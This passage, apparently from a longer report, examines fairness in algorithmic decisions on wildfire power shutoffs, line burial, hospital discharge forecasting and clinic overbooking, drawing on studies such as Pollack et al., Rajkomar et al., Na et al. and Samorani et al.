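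The 1% figure is encouraging but probably makes the method look better than it is. The test network had many generators and alternative routes, so the software could switch off many lines and still supply most customers. But if a mountain town depends on a single line and that line is dangerous, the utility can keep the power on only by accepting the fire risk, burying the line or supplying local power.

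The method also measures losses in energy rather than as a share of demand. Suppose a city that needs 1,000 MWh a day loses 100, while a town that needs 10 loses all 10. The next day, each MWh cut from the city carries ten times the penalty of one cut from the town, although the whole town had no power. Dividing past losses by demand would correct this.

Computing time is another obstacle. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) notes that conventional optimisation scales very poorly to larger networks, and uses machine learning to reach decisions faster. Using machine learning would make it harder to explain to the people who lose power why particular lines were switched off, unless the utility also published the objective and checked each solution against it.

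The order in which power returns can also be unfair, because crews have to inspect lines before switching them on. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), a study of disaster recovery, finds that helping poorly served areas can require crews to change the order of repairs. Directing scarce power to vulnerable communities that are already reconnected can sometimes cost little extra.

### Which lines to bury

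Burying a line removes its fire risk and the need to switch it off, but costs millions of dollars a mile, so utilities must decide which communities benefit first. They could favour areas that score high on a vulnerability index, which combines data such as income, health and housing. But *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) warns that a single ranking for a census tract can hide particular needs, such as reliance on medical equipment.

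*Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2025) tested two such indices on a synthetic version of the Texas grid. One was the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST), which the Biden administration used to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged areas. The other was the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

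The budget was $1 billion, enough to bury about 143 miles of power line at $7 million a mile. The software selected which lines to bury, and which to switch off during five days of high fire risk in June 2021. Some versions required 40% of the money, or 40% of the reduction in outages, to go to areas the index marked as vulnerable. Others used max-min fairness between racial and ethnic groups, minimising the share of electricity demand that went unmet for the worst-off group.

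| Rule for choosing lines | Everyone | Indigenous | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22% | 2.52% | 1.70% | 1.12% |
| Least total loss | 0.33% | 0.97% | 0.48% | 0.29% |
| 40% of budget, CEJST | 0.35% | 1.07% | 0.48% | 0.34% |
| 40% of outage reduction, CEJST | 0.45% | 1.41% | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 40% of budget, SVI | 0.37% | 1.18% | 0.51% | 0.35% |
| 40% of outage reduction, SVI | 0.37% | 0.88% | 0.49% | 0.37% |
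| Max-min fairness | 0.49% | 0.75% | 0.67% | 0.49% |
| Max-min fairness and 40% of outage reduction, SVI | 0.45% | 0.75% | 0.64% | 0.43% |

*Share of electricity demand lost by each group*

Three of the four index rules left Indigenous Texans worse off than a plan that ignored vulnerability. Pollack and colleagues attribute this to what they call the "curse of aggregation". Indigenous people make up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where their share is highest, so the tract's average doesn't reflect their disadvantage. The rules also probably directed money to sparsely populated areas and expensive lines, which left less to spend elsewhere.

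Max-min fairness cut the loss for the worst-off group, Indigenous Texans, from 0.97% to 0.75%. But it raised the overall loss by almost half, and Hispanic Texans' loss from 0.48% to 0.67%. Part of the overall increase was avoidable, because adding the SVI rule produced the same 0.75% for Indigenous Texans with a lower overall loss. Max-min fairness alone rates the two plans equally, since it measures only the worst-off group's loss. A planner could fix this by first finding the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group, then choosing the lines that minimise the overall loss without pushing any group above that level.

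These results concern an invented grid in a state whose utilities haven't traditionally used wildfire shutoffs. Pollack and colleagues also assume that an outage affects each group at a location in proportion to its numbers, so the group figures reflect where people live and don't capture differences between streets within a location. The results are still a good reason to test an index against the specific hazard before using it to allocate funding.

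### What outsiders can check

California requires utilities to disclose far more about wildfire shutoffs than Texas utilities disclosed about their 2021 blackouts. For each circuit, PG&E must report when the power went off and came back on, how many customers lost it, and how many of those were in the Medical Baseline programme or had other access needs. It must also compare its thresholds with the forecast and the actual weather. The regulator, CPUC, keeps an archive called *PSPS Post-Event Reports*, which includes a summary of events since October 2013.

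Residents can use these records to check whether the wind on a local circuit reached the published threshold, and researchers can use them to count how often each circuit has been shut off. But the reports can contain mistakes. PG&E later raised the number of circuits it had considered switching off in June 2025 from 47 to 67, and reduced its count of affected high-voltage facilities from 22 to nine.

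Identifying who lives on a circuit is harder. PSE Healthy Energy (2023), a research group, complained that the locations of disconnected segments were mostly unavailable and that utilities didn't have to report the income or demographics of all affected households. Wilner and colleagues therefore had to assume that affected customers were spread evenly along each circuit and had no power for the whole event. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs* page now offers maps of the areas cut off and data by census tract, but researchers still have to infer income and ethnicity from the neighbourhood, which risks the same aggregation problem as the vulnerability indices.

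Testing the risk models is even harder. PG&E describes their inputs and reports their results, but an outsider can't rerun them from the report, and no one can observe a fire that a shutoff prevented. The best evidence is the damage crews find before they restore power, such as a fallen line or a branch caught in the wires. In July 2026 they found none, although gusts reached 55 mph. One such event proves little, because a small chance of a catastrophic fire can justify a shutoff even if nothing breaks.

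An auditor could compare the predicted damage with the damage found over many events. Suppose the outage model gave each of 500 line segments a 2% chance of damage over a season, for an expected total of about ten damaged segments. If crews found only one, the model would almost certainly be overestimating the danger, since one or fewer would occur in only about one season in 2,000 if the model were correct. Storm damage comes in clusters, so a real test would need several seasons. It would also need the predicted probability for every segment, including those PG&E left on, recorded before the shutoff.

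The commission has set no limit on how often or how long the same household can lose power, so even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't settle whether PG&E shares the outages fairly. The commission could require PG&E to publish each circuit's total hours without power over the past three years, and to offer batteries or prioritise repairs once that total passed a set threshold. Outsiders could use the switching times PG&E already reports to check whether it complied.

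## Predicting hospital stays to free beds: the Chicago postcode case

A hospital's forecast of when patients will leave can be accurate and still lead to unfair decisions. At University of Chicago Medicine, data scientists found that adding patients' postcodes improved their forecast of hospital stays, but acting on that forecast would have directed help towards patients from richer, whiter neighbourhoods.

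### Helping patients leave sooner

The number of beds a hospital needs is roughly its daily admissions times the average stay. If 100 patients arrive each day and stay for five days, they fill 500 beds. Cutting the average stay by half a day would free 50 beds.

A patient who is well enough to leave hospital may still be waiting for a nursing-home place or equipment to use at home. Case managers arrange these things but can't attend to everyone at once. They can use a model that predicts length of stay to identify the patients likely to leave soon and help them first.

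In such a system, machine learning only forecasts how long patients will stay. Hospital managers choose the rule that gives priority to patients likely to leave early, and doctors decide when each patient is well enough to go. The rule has a sensible rationale, because an hour's work for a patient who is almost ready to leave may free a bed that night, while a seriously ill patient can't go home even with a case manager's help.

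### What happened in Chicago

The Chicago team started work at the end of 2017 and trained its model on three years of records, according to Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*. The first version used only clinical data. When the team added other information, postcode was one of the best predictors. Patients from poor and predominantly African American neighbourhoods stayed longer, and the team couldn't work out why.

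In an interview for *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* (Wood, 2018), Marshall Chin, a professor of health-care ethics at the university, said the hospital would have given extra case management to a mostly white, more affluent group instead of the patients who needed more help. The data scientists discovered this during development, before the hospital had used the model to direct any help, and Chin said they were "horrified".

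The main published account is *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin wrote with researchers at Google. The paper presents the case as hypothetical and identifies Chicago as its basis only in the conclusion. It credits the data scientists and experts from the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee with discovering the problem together, whereas Chin's interview suggests that the data scientists saw it first and then went to the committee. Testing for accuracy alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the postcode made the forecast more accurate.

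The two groups then wrote a local checklist for building and deploying models. Neither Chin's interview nor the 2018 article reports what the checklist contains, how large the gain in accuracy was, how many patients would have missed out, or whether the hospital later used a revised model. The case shows how the problem can arise, but not how large it would have been or how well the checklist works.

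### Why deleting the postcode may not be enough

Removing the postcode may not solve the problem, because a complex model can often infer the missing information from other data. Removing inputs may also make predictions worse for everyone. For these reasons, Rajkomar and colleagues deliberately don't recommend "unawareness", the principle that a model should not use group membership as an input.

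Postcode is a strong proxy for race around Chicago. In *The Role of Bedside Medication Delivery in Reducing Hospital Readmissions*, 78% of patients from Maywood, a Chicago suburb, were Black, compared with 19% of patients from elsewhere. But medical records contain many other proxies, including insurance. Chesley, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Length of Stay Among Severely Ill Patients*, studied 102,362 patients at 27 American hospitals, of whom 14% were Black. Among those insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, the share was 42%. A model given only the type of insurance therefore has some information about race.

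Gaps in a patient's record can also act as a proxy. Chin pointed out that poorer patients may split their admissions between hospitals, while affluent patients more often have a continuous source of care. A model trained on one hospital's records then has less complete histories for the poorer patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes a study of asthma prediction in which 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children, and the model made more errors for the poorer group.

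Even if the model ignores postcodes, an auditor still needs them to check whether people from poorer areas get less help.

### How an accurate forecast can misdirect help

Suppose the forecast were perfect. It would still answer a different question from the one a case manager faces. The benefit of helping patient $i$ is

$$b_i=L_i^{\text{without help}}-L_i^{\text{with help}},$$

where $L_i$ is the length of stay. A length-of-stay model predicts how long a patient will stay under the hospital's usual practice, not how much that stay would shorten with help.

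If one patient will leave tomorrow and another will leave in four days because nobody has arranged home oxygen, a case manager could save two hours for the first and a day and a half for the second. The Chicago rule sends the case manager to the first because it ranks patients by how soon they are expected to leave, when it should rank them by how much bed time the help would save. In this example, helping the second patient is fairer and also frees more bed time, so the hospital doesn't face a trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

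Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, also note that ranking patients by their predicted risk of returning to hospital doesn't identify who will benefit from a particular intervention. The best-known example of this kind of error is American software that used health costs as a proxy for need when it selected patients for extra care. Correcting the resulting racial disparity would have raised Black patients' share of that help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

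Retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose patients from a rich district stay 5.0 days on average and those from a poor district stay 5.3, and a case manager shortens a stay by half a day. If 80% of the rich district's patients and 20% of the poor district's get a case manager, the averages fall to 4.6 and 5.2 days. The gap doubles from 0.3 days to 0.6, and a model trained on the new records will rank the rich district's patients even further ahead.

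The hospital could keep the postcode but reverse the rule: it would use the forecast to find patients at risk of a long delay and start arranging their discharge on the day they arrive. That would direct help towards the neighbourhoods that the original plan disadvantaged. It would work only if case managers can shorten those stays, which the hospital would have to test.

### Who stays longer after adjustment for illness

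Stays could be longer in poorer neighbourhoods because the patients are sicker. *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay* (Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim, 2021) found small differences by income. Among patients who went home, wealthier ones left 0.16 days, or about four hours, sooner than poorer ones. Black patients stayed longer than white patients overall, but among patients on Medicaid, white patients stayed longer.

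The racial gap varies greatly with the illness:

| Patients | Black patients compared with white | Hispanic patients compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 1.26 days longer | 0.22 days shorter |
| Acute respiratory failure | 0.97 days longer | 0.47 days shorter |
| Mitral-valve procedures | 6% longer | 7% longer |
| Injuries from falls, older adults | 1.0 day shorter | 1.0 day shorter |

*Length of stay after adjustment for other factors*

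The figures for sepsis and respiratory failure come from Chesley and colleagues, who matched patients on age, insurance, severity of illness, other conditions and how crowded the hospital was. For sepsis, the gap was 1.24 days when they matched only on basic demographics and 1.26 after the other adjustments, so differences in measured illness don't explain it. Their list of matching variables doesn't include the hospital itself, so part of the gap could arise because Black patients more often go to hospitals where everyone stays longer. In *Association Between Patient Diversity in Hospitals and Racial/Ethnic Differences*, Ghosh, Unruh and colleagues (2022) found that the adjusted gap between Black and white patients was smallest in the most diverse hospitals, which also suggests that the hospital matters.

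*Racial Disparities in Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair Versus Open Mitral Valve Surgery* (2026) reports that Black heart valve patients stayed 7.8 days and white patients 5.6, a gap of 39%, but most of this difference disappeared after adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy and risk stratification of the score for trauma triage* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for falls. A hospital therefore can't assume that its forecast will disadvantage the same group on every ward.

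Even a small difference between groups in average predicted stay can matter when help is scarce. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped distributions of predicted stay, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If case managers help the 10% of patients with the shortest predicted stays, they will reach about 12% of the group with the shorter average and 8% of the other.

### Discharge alerts at seven hospitals

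*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut put into daily use across seven hospitals with more than 2,400 beds. By April 2023, over 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using it.

Each night, software extracts every inpatient's records, including test results, vital signs, orders and the time since any previous admission. By morning, machine-learning models have estimated each patient's chance of leaving within 24 and 48 hours, their risks of dying and of needing intensive care, and where they are likely to go after discharge. Each hospital has its own models, which combine many decision trees. A chart shows staff which factors raised or lowered each prediction.

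A green alert marks patients who are likely to leave soon. At the main hospital, the original alert required a 50% chance of discharge. In tests, it flagged 60% of the patients who left within 48 hours, and 70% of the patients it flagged left in that time. After three months, staff asked for more alerts, in effect judging a missed discharge to be worse than a false alert. The team lowered the thresholds to 25% for the next 24 hours and 40% for the next 48. The alert then flagged 75% of the patients who left, but only 62% of flagged patients left within the predicted time.

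The forecasts beat the doctors' own expected discharge dates at all seven hospitals. At the main hospital, half of the patients whom doctors expected to leave within 48 hours did so. That share rose to 72% when the doctor and the alert agreed. Patients flagged by either the doctor or the alert made up 88% of departures, compared with 68% for doctors alone. A ward can't have both gains at once, because they come from different ways of combining the forecasts.

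### Shorter than what?

The average stay fell by 0.67 days only in comparison with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Na and colleagues compared 15 units that had fully adopted the tool with 12 that hadn't, using the same three months of each year. Between 2021 and 2023, stays rose from 4.76 to 4.98 days in the first group and from 4.96 to 5.85 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

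$$(5.85-4.96)-(4.98-4.76)=0.67\text{ days}.$$

That would save 33,114 patient-days a year in the 15 units, or about 91 beds. But the calculation assumes that stays would have risen equally in both groups without the tool. The hospitals didn't assign units at random, and five of the 12 comparison units specialise in cardiology, while only two of the 15 units with the tool cover it. Some doctors in the comparison units also used the predictions, which could make the estimate too low.

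The evidence on readmissions is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Patients who left with a green alert were 3.1 percentage points less likely to return within 30 days than those who left without one. Because the data come from January to April 2022, before the models went into production, they show that the alert tends to identify patients who can leave safely, but not that using it prevents readmissions.

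The refereed version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, lowers the estimated effect to 0.63 days and the expected annual benefit from $55–72 million to $52–67 million. It also finds that doctors start the administrative work for discharge earlier, which is a plausible explanation for the shorter stays.

*Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the predictions appeared in the hospitals' main record system, and nearly every medical inpatient had one within 24 hours of admission. Hartford reported that stays were about 5% shorter than before, or a quarter of a day on a five-day stay, but credited this to the tool together with better ward meetings and assigning doctors to particular units. Because this is a simple before-and-after comparison, it neither contradicts the earlier estimate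 nor isolates the tool's effect. Hartford also helped create the company behind the tool, which is a reason to want an independent evaluation.

### Who benefits at Hartford

Na and colleagues report accuracy separately for each hospital, but not by race, income, insurance or language. They also don't compare how much shorter hospital stays became for different groups. Earlier models for the main hospital used insurance as an input, which makes the missing comparison more important.

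Hartford's approach may be fairer than the original Chicago plan. Staff review every patient, and when the doctor's discharge date differs from the forecast, they look for an obstacle they can remove. That could help a patient whom doctors are keeping in hospital out of habit. But if a hospital has always been slow to arrange care for patients from one district, a model trained on its records will predict long stays for them. The doctor's late date will then match the forecast, so the delay won't prompt a discussion.

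The models also lacked some of the information most relevant to such delays. Social and practical problems, such as a care home that hasn't yet approved a transfer, usually appear in nursing and case-management notes that the models didn't use.

The order in which hospitals got the tool raises another concern. One of the seven, which the paper calls Hospital F, gives special attention to "the most vulnerable and poor patients". When its doctors forecast discharges within 48 hours, they ranked a patient who left above one who stayed only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The model did so 82% of the time, the largest improvement at any of the hospitals. Yet none of Hospital F's units had fully adopted the tool by April 2023, because the hospital had no regular ward meetings to fit it into.

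Rajkomar and colleagues call it "privilege bias" when models are unavailable where disadvantaged patients get their care. Testing the software's accuracy by race wouldn't reveal this bias, because it comes from where the hospitals introduced the software. Hospital F's units also make up four of the 12 in the comparison group, so if stays there got longer for unrelated reasons, the software would look more effective than it is.

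### Control rooms and British hospitals

Some hospitals run command centres, where staff track beds across many wards and decide where to move patients. These staff can use forecasts of total discharges instead of a score for each patient. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* that such forecasts could help a hospital decide when to transfer patients with simpler needs to a neighbouring hospital, which would shorten waits for a bed in the emergency department.

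A forecast of 40 discharges doesn't rank anyone, so there are no individual scores to compare between groups. The way staff act on the forecast can still be unfair, so an equality check would have to examine who waits longest for a bed and which patients the hospital moves further from their families.

Researchers in Britain have started to compare groups when predicting length of stay. Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, use two standard corrections for bias. One sets a separate cut-off for each group after training, and the other trains the model under a limit on the gap between groups. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) includes data from Great Ormond Street Hospital, an NHS children's hospital in London,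 and breaks down performance by ethnicity and sex. But the London data cover only 302 cases. If an ethnic group made up a tenth of them, a measured accuracy of 88% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, enough to hide a serious gap.

### Language models that read the notes

Language models can use the written notes that Hartford's models largely missed. In *Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge* (2026), Bell, Guzman and colleagues gave Llama 3.3-70B the recent clinical notes of 1,000 inpatients and asked it whether each would leave that day. Reviewers examined 202 errors and found that in 178 of them, the model had wrongly predicted that the patient would stay. It was too cautious, and gave too much weight to complex surgery or events early in the stay and too little to the patient's current condition.

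In the other 24 errors, the model wrongly predicted that a patient would leave. Some of these errors came from sparse or outdated notes, which could become a fairness problem if staff write less about some patients, such as those who don't speak English. Bell and colleagues report no comparison between patient groups. Their model dates from late 2024 and is far weaker than the best ones now available, so its error rate is a poor guide to current performance.

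A better model wouldn't remove the proxy problem. Patient notes may include details of housing, family and work, so a language model could infer much of what a postcode reveals even if the hospital deleted every address.

### Auditing the help as well as the forecast

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested fairness methods on predictions that included prolonged stays. They warn that such methods can't detect or correct unfairness in the effects of the intervention that follows. Invented figures for two districts show what an audit of predictions alone could miss:

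| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Patients nearly ready to leave | 200 | 200 |
| Correct forecasts | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who got a case manager | 120 | 60 |
| Average delay after being well enough to leave | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 12% | 16% |

The forecast is equally accurate for both districts, but the richer one gets twice as much help. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a check of a model used to assign care managers at UC Davis Health in California. The check compares predicted with actual hospital visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. This is a useful test of the forecast, but the hospital would also need to count who got a care manager.

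Hospitals can do this with simple methods. *The Role of Bedside Medication Delivery in Reducing Hospital Readmissions* includes a table of who enrolled in a service that brings patients their medicines before they leave. Enrollment was 73% among Maywood patients and 77% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 88% among Medicaid patients and 72% among those with private insurance. A similar table for case management in Chicago would have shown the problem immediately.

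Equal shares are only a starting point, because one group may need more help. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest adjusting the comparison for relevant differences between patients. For discharge, these could include how ill the patient is and whether they need a care-home place. The auditor shouldn't adjust for past length of stay, since past delays may be part of the unfairness. If a gap remains, the hospital can change the thresholds for help, as Chin proposed, or rank patients by the delay a case manager could prevent.

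A green alert can pressure staff as well as help them, so readmissions need a separate check. If the alert comes too early for patients who live alone, staff may send them home before anyone has arranged support. The shorter stay would then look like a success until the patient came back. The auditor should compare readmissions within seven and 30 days for each group, and also count deaths after discharge, since patients who die at home don't appear in the readmission figures.

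An auditor would need about 2,400 patients in each group being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in readmissions from 15% to 18%. Hartford's 15 units treat about 49,000 patients a year, so a group that made up a tenth of them would reach 2,400 in six months. A small hospital would need several years or partners with similar systems.

The best time to collect the evidence is during the launch. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually gets the tool but on a different date. If the hospital picks the dates at random, it can compare the help each group of patients received, their delays and their readmissions before and after each start. Hartford already introduced its tool in stages, so randomising the order among units that were ready would have taken little extra effort and made the 0.67-day estimate much more convincing.

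## Clinic overbooking and surgical waiting lists

Clinics use forecasts of who will miss an appointment to decide who waits longest to see the doctor. A missed appointment, or no-show, wastes time the doctor could have spent with another patient. Many clinics therefore overbook, giving two patients the same slot in the hope that only one will come. In predictive overbooking, a machine-learning model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and a scheduling program uses those estimates to choose who shares a slot.

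People often miss appointments for reasons they can't easily control. *Preventing patient absenteeism* lists lack of insurance, poor access to transport and mental illness as common among patients who have missed visits. These problems are unequally spread. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* describes a 2016 study of 44 American clinics in which African American patients missed appointments about 1.8 times as often as white patients, and Hispanic patients about twice as often.

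### Two patients in one slot

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five patients and four half-hour slots, starting at 9:00. The program books A at 9:00, D and E together at 9:30, C at 10:00 and B at 10:30. Suppose the chance of attending is 90% each for A and B and 60% each for C, D and E, and every appointment takes exactly 30 minutes.

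The chance that D and E both arrive is $0.6\times0.6=36\%$. If they do, one of them waits half an hour, and so does C, whose appointment starts late. B waits only if C, D and E all come, and the chance of that is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. Among patients who turn up, C, D and E wait 9.6 minutes on average, while A and B wait 3.2 minutes.

The program chooses this order because it reduces the expected total wait. If A and B shared the 9:30 slot instead, both would arrive 81% of the time, and the expected wait would rise from 23 minutes to 48.

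When overbooking causes delays, only the patients who turn up have to wait. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* gives the hypothetical example of an hourly worker who misses a check-up because she can't get time off. The clinic double-books her next appointment, she attends, and she loses an extra hour's pay while she waits. That could make it harder for her to come again, and another absence would lower her predicted attendance further.

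### Longer waits for Black patients

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this problem with records from a large specialty clinic. Jercich's *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients* reports that the data covered about 40,000 appointments on the US East Coast. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm is used* (2023).

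The standard scheduling method minimises

$$\sum_i W_i+\beta\,O+\gamma\,I,$$

where $W_i$ is the expected wait of patient $i$, $O$ is the doctor's overtime, $I$ is the doctor's idle time, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the doctor's time counts. Race doesn't appear in the formula. Yet the resulting schedules made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients, because the model predicted, accurately on average, that they were less likely to attend.

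Samorani and colleagues compared several remedies in computer experiments:

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | – |
| Same predicted attendance for everyone | None | 14% |
| Prediction without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the longest individual waits | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the worse-off racial group | Not significant | 1% |

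*Efficiency is the weighted total of waiting, overtime and idle time*

Removing postcode, marital status and employment status made the predictions less accurate and still left a third of the gap, because a patient's history of missed appointments correlates with race. Removing that history too would reduce the gap further, but the clinic would lose one of its most useful predictors and move closer to the first remedy, with its 14% loss.

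### Minimising the wait of the worse-off group

The most successful remedy leaves the predictions alone and changes what the scheduling program does with them:

1. The model predicts each patient's attendance from all the available data.
2. For each possible schedule, the program calculates the average expected wait of Black patients and of everyone else.
3. It takes the longer of the two averages and adds the weighted overtime and idle time.
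4. It chooses the schedule with the lowest result.

In simplified form, the first term of the formula changes from $\sum_i W_i$ to $\max_g \bar W_g$, where $\bar W_g$ is the average wait in group $g$. This applies max-min fairness to groups instead of individuals.

In the five-patient example, let C, D and E be Black and A and B white. With the shared slot still at 9:30, the main options are:

| Order | Average wait of C, D and E | Average wait of A and B | Expected total wait |
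|---|---|---|---|
| A, D+E, C, B | 9.6 min | 3.2 min | 23 min |
| A, D+E, B, C | 9.2 min | 5.4 min | 26 min |
| C, D+E, A, B | 6.0 min | 10.3 min | 29 min |

The standard method picks the first order, while the new one picks the second because its worse-off group waits only 9.2 minutes. The second order adds three minutes of total waiting but no overtime. The third would make the white patients the worse-off group. A real clinic has many more patients to rearrange, which probably helps explain how Samorani and colleagues could remove the gap while making the schedule only 1% worse.

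That cost would be trivial for most clinics, but the estimate comes from experiments on one clinic's data. Santa Clara Magazine reports that healthcare organisations asked about adopting the method, but nobody appears to have published results from a working clinic or independently repeated the comparison elsewhere.

The method also protects only the groups that someone specifies. A Black patient with a car and a flexible job would benefit from the adjustment, but a white patient who relies on an unreliable bus could still share a slot every time. Minimising the longest individual waits would protect both patients. This approach looks worse in the comparison partly because Samorani and colleagues judge fairness by the racial gap. A clinic that cared about poverty as well as race might reasonably accept the 4% loss.

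Shanklin and colleagues suggest reserving perhaps 20% of the good slots for the third of patients most likely to miss their appointments, another option that doesn't use race. They also defend using race openly, arguing that "colourblind" rules help preserve existing inequality. Samorani told Healthcare Brew in 2023 that the use of protected characteristics in healthcare scheduling was "quite unregulated", unlike in lending or hiring.

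Other researchers protect individuals directly. *Mitigating Delays and Unfairness in Appointment Systems* (2017) proposed scheduling for the worst-off participant first, then the next worst-off, using a measure of how often and by how much delays exceed a threshold. In *Equitable Appointment Scheduling at a Healthcare Clinic*, Dada, Semple and Williams (2023) capped expected waits. They found that equal gaps between appointments, which many clinics use, are a poor way to do this, and that each gap should depend on the appointments before it. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024), which cites the finding on racial bias, also limits each patient's wait.

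A 10-minute cap on each patient's expected wait would rule out all three orders in the table, because the patient after the shared slot has an expected wait of 10.8 minutes. The clinic could comply by moving D and E to the last slot, where nobody follows them. Expected overtime would then rise from about six minutes to 11, so the doctor would bear more of the burden of overbooking.

### The no-show model in a widely used records system

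In January 2020 three doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, criticised a model in Epic's patient-records system that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. The doctors warned that overbooking based on the model could systematically divert care from already marginalised people.

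UCSF rebuilt the model without personal characteristics, but the doctors concluded that this wasn't enough. In *Hidden in the Data*, a podcast from The DEI Shift, Murray explained that past absences may reflect a lack of transport, childcare or sick leave. If such a patient does come, she may have to share the doctor's time with someone else despite having the greatest need. Murray also said that a large academic hospital can employ people to test a vendor's model, while a community hospital may have no data scientists and use the model without testing it.

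*No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* (Mason, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic later removed race and sex from its model because of concerns about harm to marginalised groups. Epic developed the second version with data from appointments between February and October 2020, just after the UCSF article appeared, so the criticism may have contributed to the change. The new version still used 22 inputs, including a postcode and the patient's past no-show rate. It resembles the remedy that left a 10% gap in Samorani's experiments, although nobody has measured the gap for Epic's model.

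The model's accuracy is also a concern. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mason and colleagues found that the second version did so 65% of the time among HIV patients in Chicago, below Epic's own range of 71 to 81%.

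In Texas, the model overestimated the risk for patients it considered likely to miss their appointments. This error is particularly bad for overbooking. If the model gives two patients each a 60% chance of missing an appointment, the clinic expects both to arrive 16% of the time, but if the true chance is 40%, both will arrive 36% of the time.

The errors also differed by race. The model predicted 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than actually occurred. A clinic that used these predictions for overbooking would put fewer Black patients in shared slots than it would with an accurate model. But if the clinic also used them to decide whom to help, Black patients would get less help than their true risk justified.

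### Offering a lift instead of a shared slot

UCSF kept its revised model but used it only to help patients attend. Becker's Hospital Review reports that no-shows fell by an average of 9% across 12 clinics compared with the year before. Other changes between the two years could explain some of the drop.

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provided stronger evidence with a randomised trial. It used an Epic model to find adult patients with at least a 15% chance of missing an appointment (Medical Xpress, 2023). Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of them and offered transport or a remote appointment to anyone who expected difficulty attending. Black patients who got a call had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who didn't. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that outreach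 can narrow racial disparities, and recommends explicit safeguards against using predictions punitively.

A clinic that helps people attend also has to reconsider its overbooking. If phone calls cut the absences of C, D and E by 36%, their chance of attending rises from 60% to about 74%. The chance that D and E both arrive then rises from 36% to 55%, so the patients who accepted help would be more likely to have to wait. The clinic would also expect four of its five booked patients to come, which is enough to fill its four slots. Having two patients share a slot would leave the doctor with less idle time but cause delays more often.

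Researchers still propose overbooking, perhaps because booking a second patient into a slot costs the clinic almost nothing, while phone calls and transport cost money. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes a model that uses demographic data to support "strategic double booking" of children's appointments. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (2026) suggests using Epic's predictions both for overbooking and for support, such as reminders and help with transport.

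The endoscopy proposal includes a potentially fairer form of overbooking, in which the clinic adds an appointment when the expected number of no-shows in a whole session passes a threshold. The forecast then determines how many people to book, and the clinic could choose who shares a slot at random or by rotation. This would cause more waiting than double-booking the patients most likely to miss their appointments, but a missed appointment would no longer count against a patient on the next visit.

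### Deprivation and the order of surgery

Some English hospitals use social disadvantage as a reason to move patients up a waiting list. In 2020 NHS England asked hospitals to identify inequalities on their lists by deprivation and ethnicity, and to take them into account when prioritising care. In August 2022, people in the most deprived areas were 2.1 times as likely as those in the most affluent areas to wait more than a year for planned treatment, according to The King's Fund's *Tackling health inequalities on NHS waiting lists* (2023).

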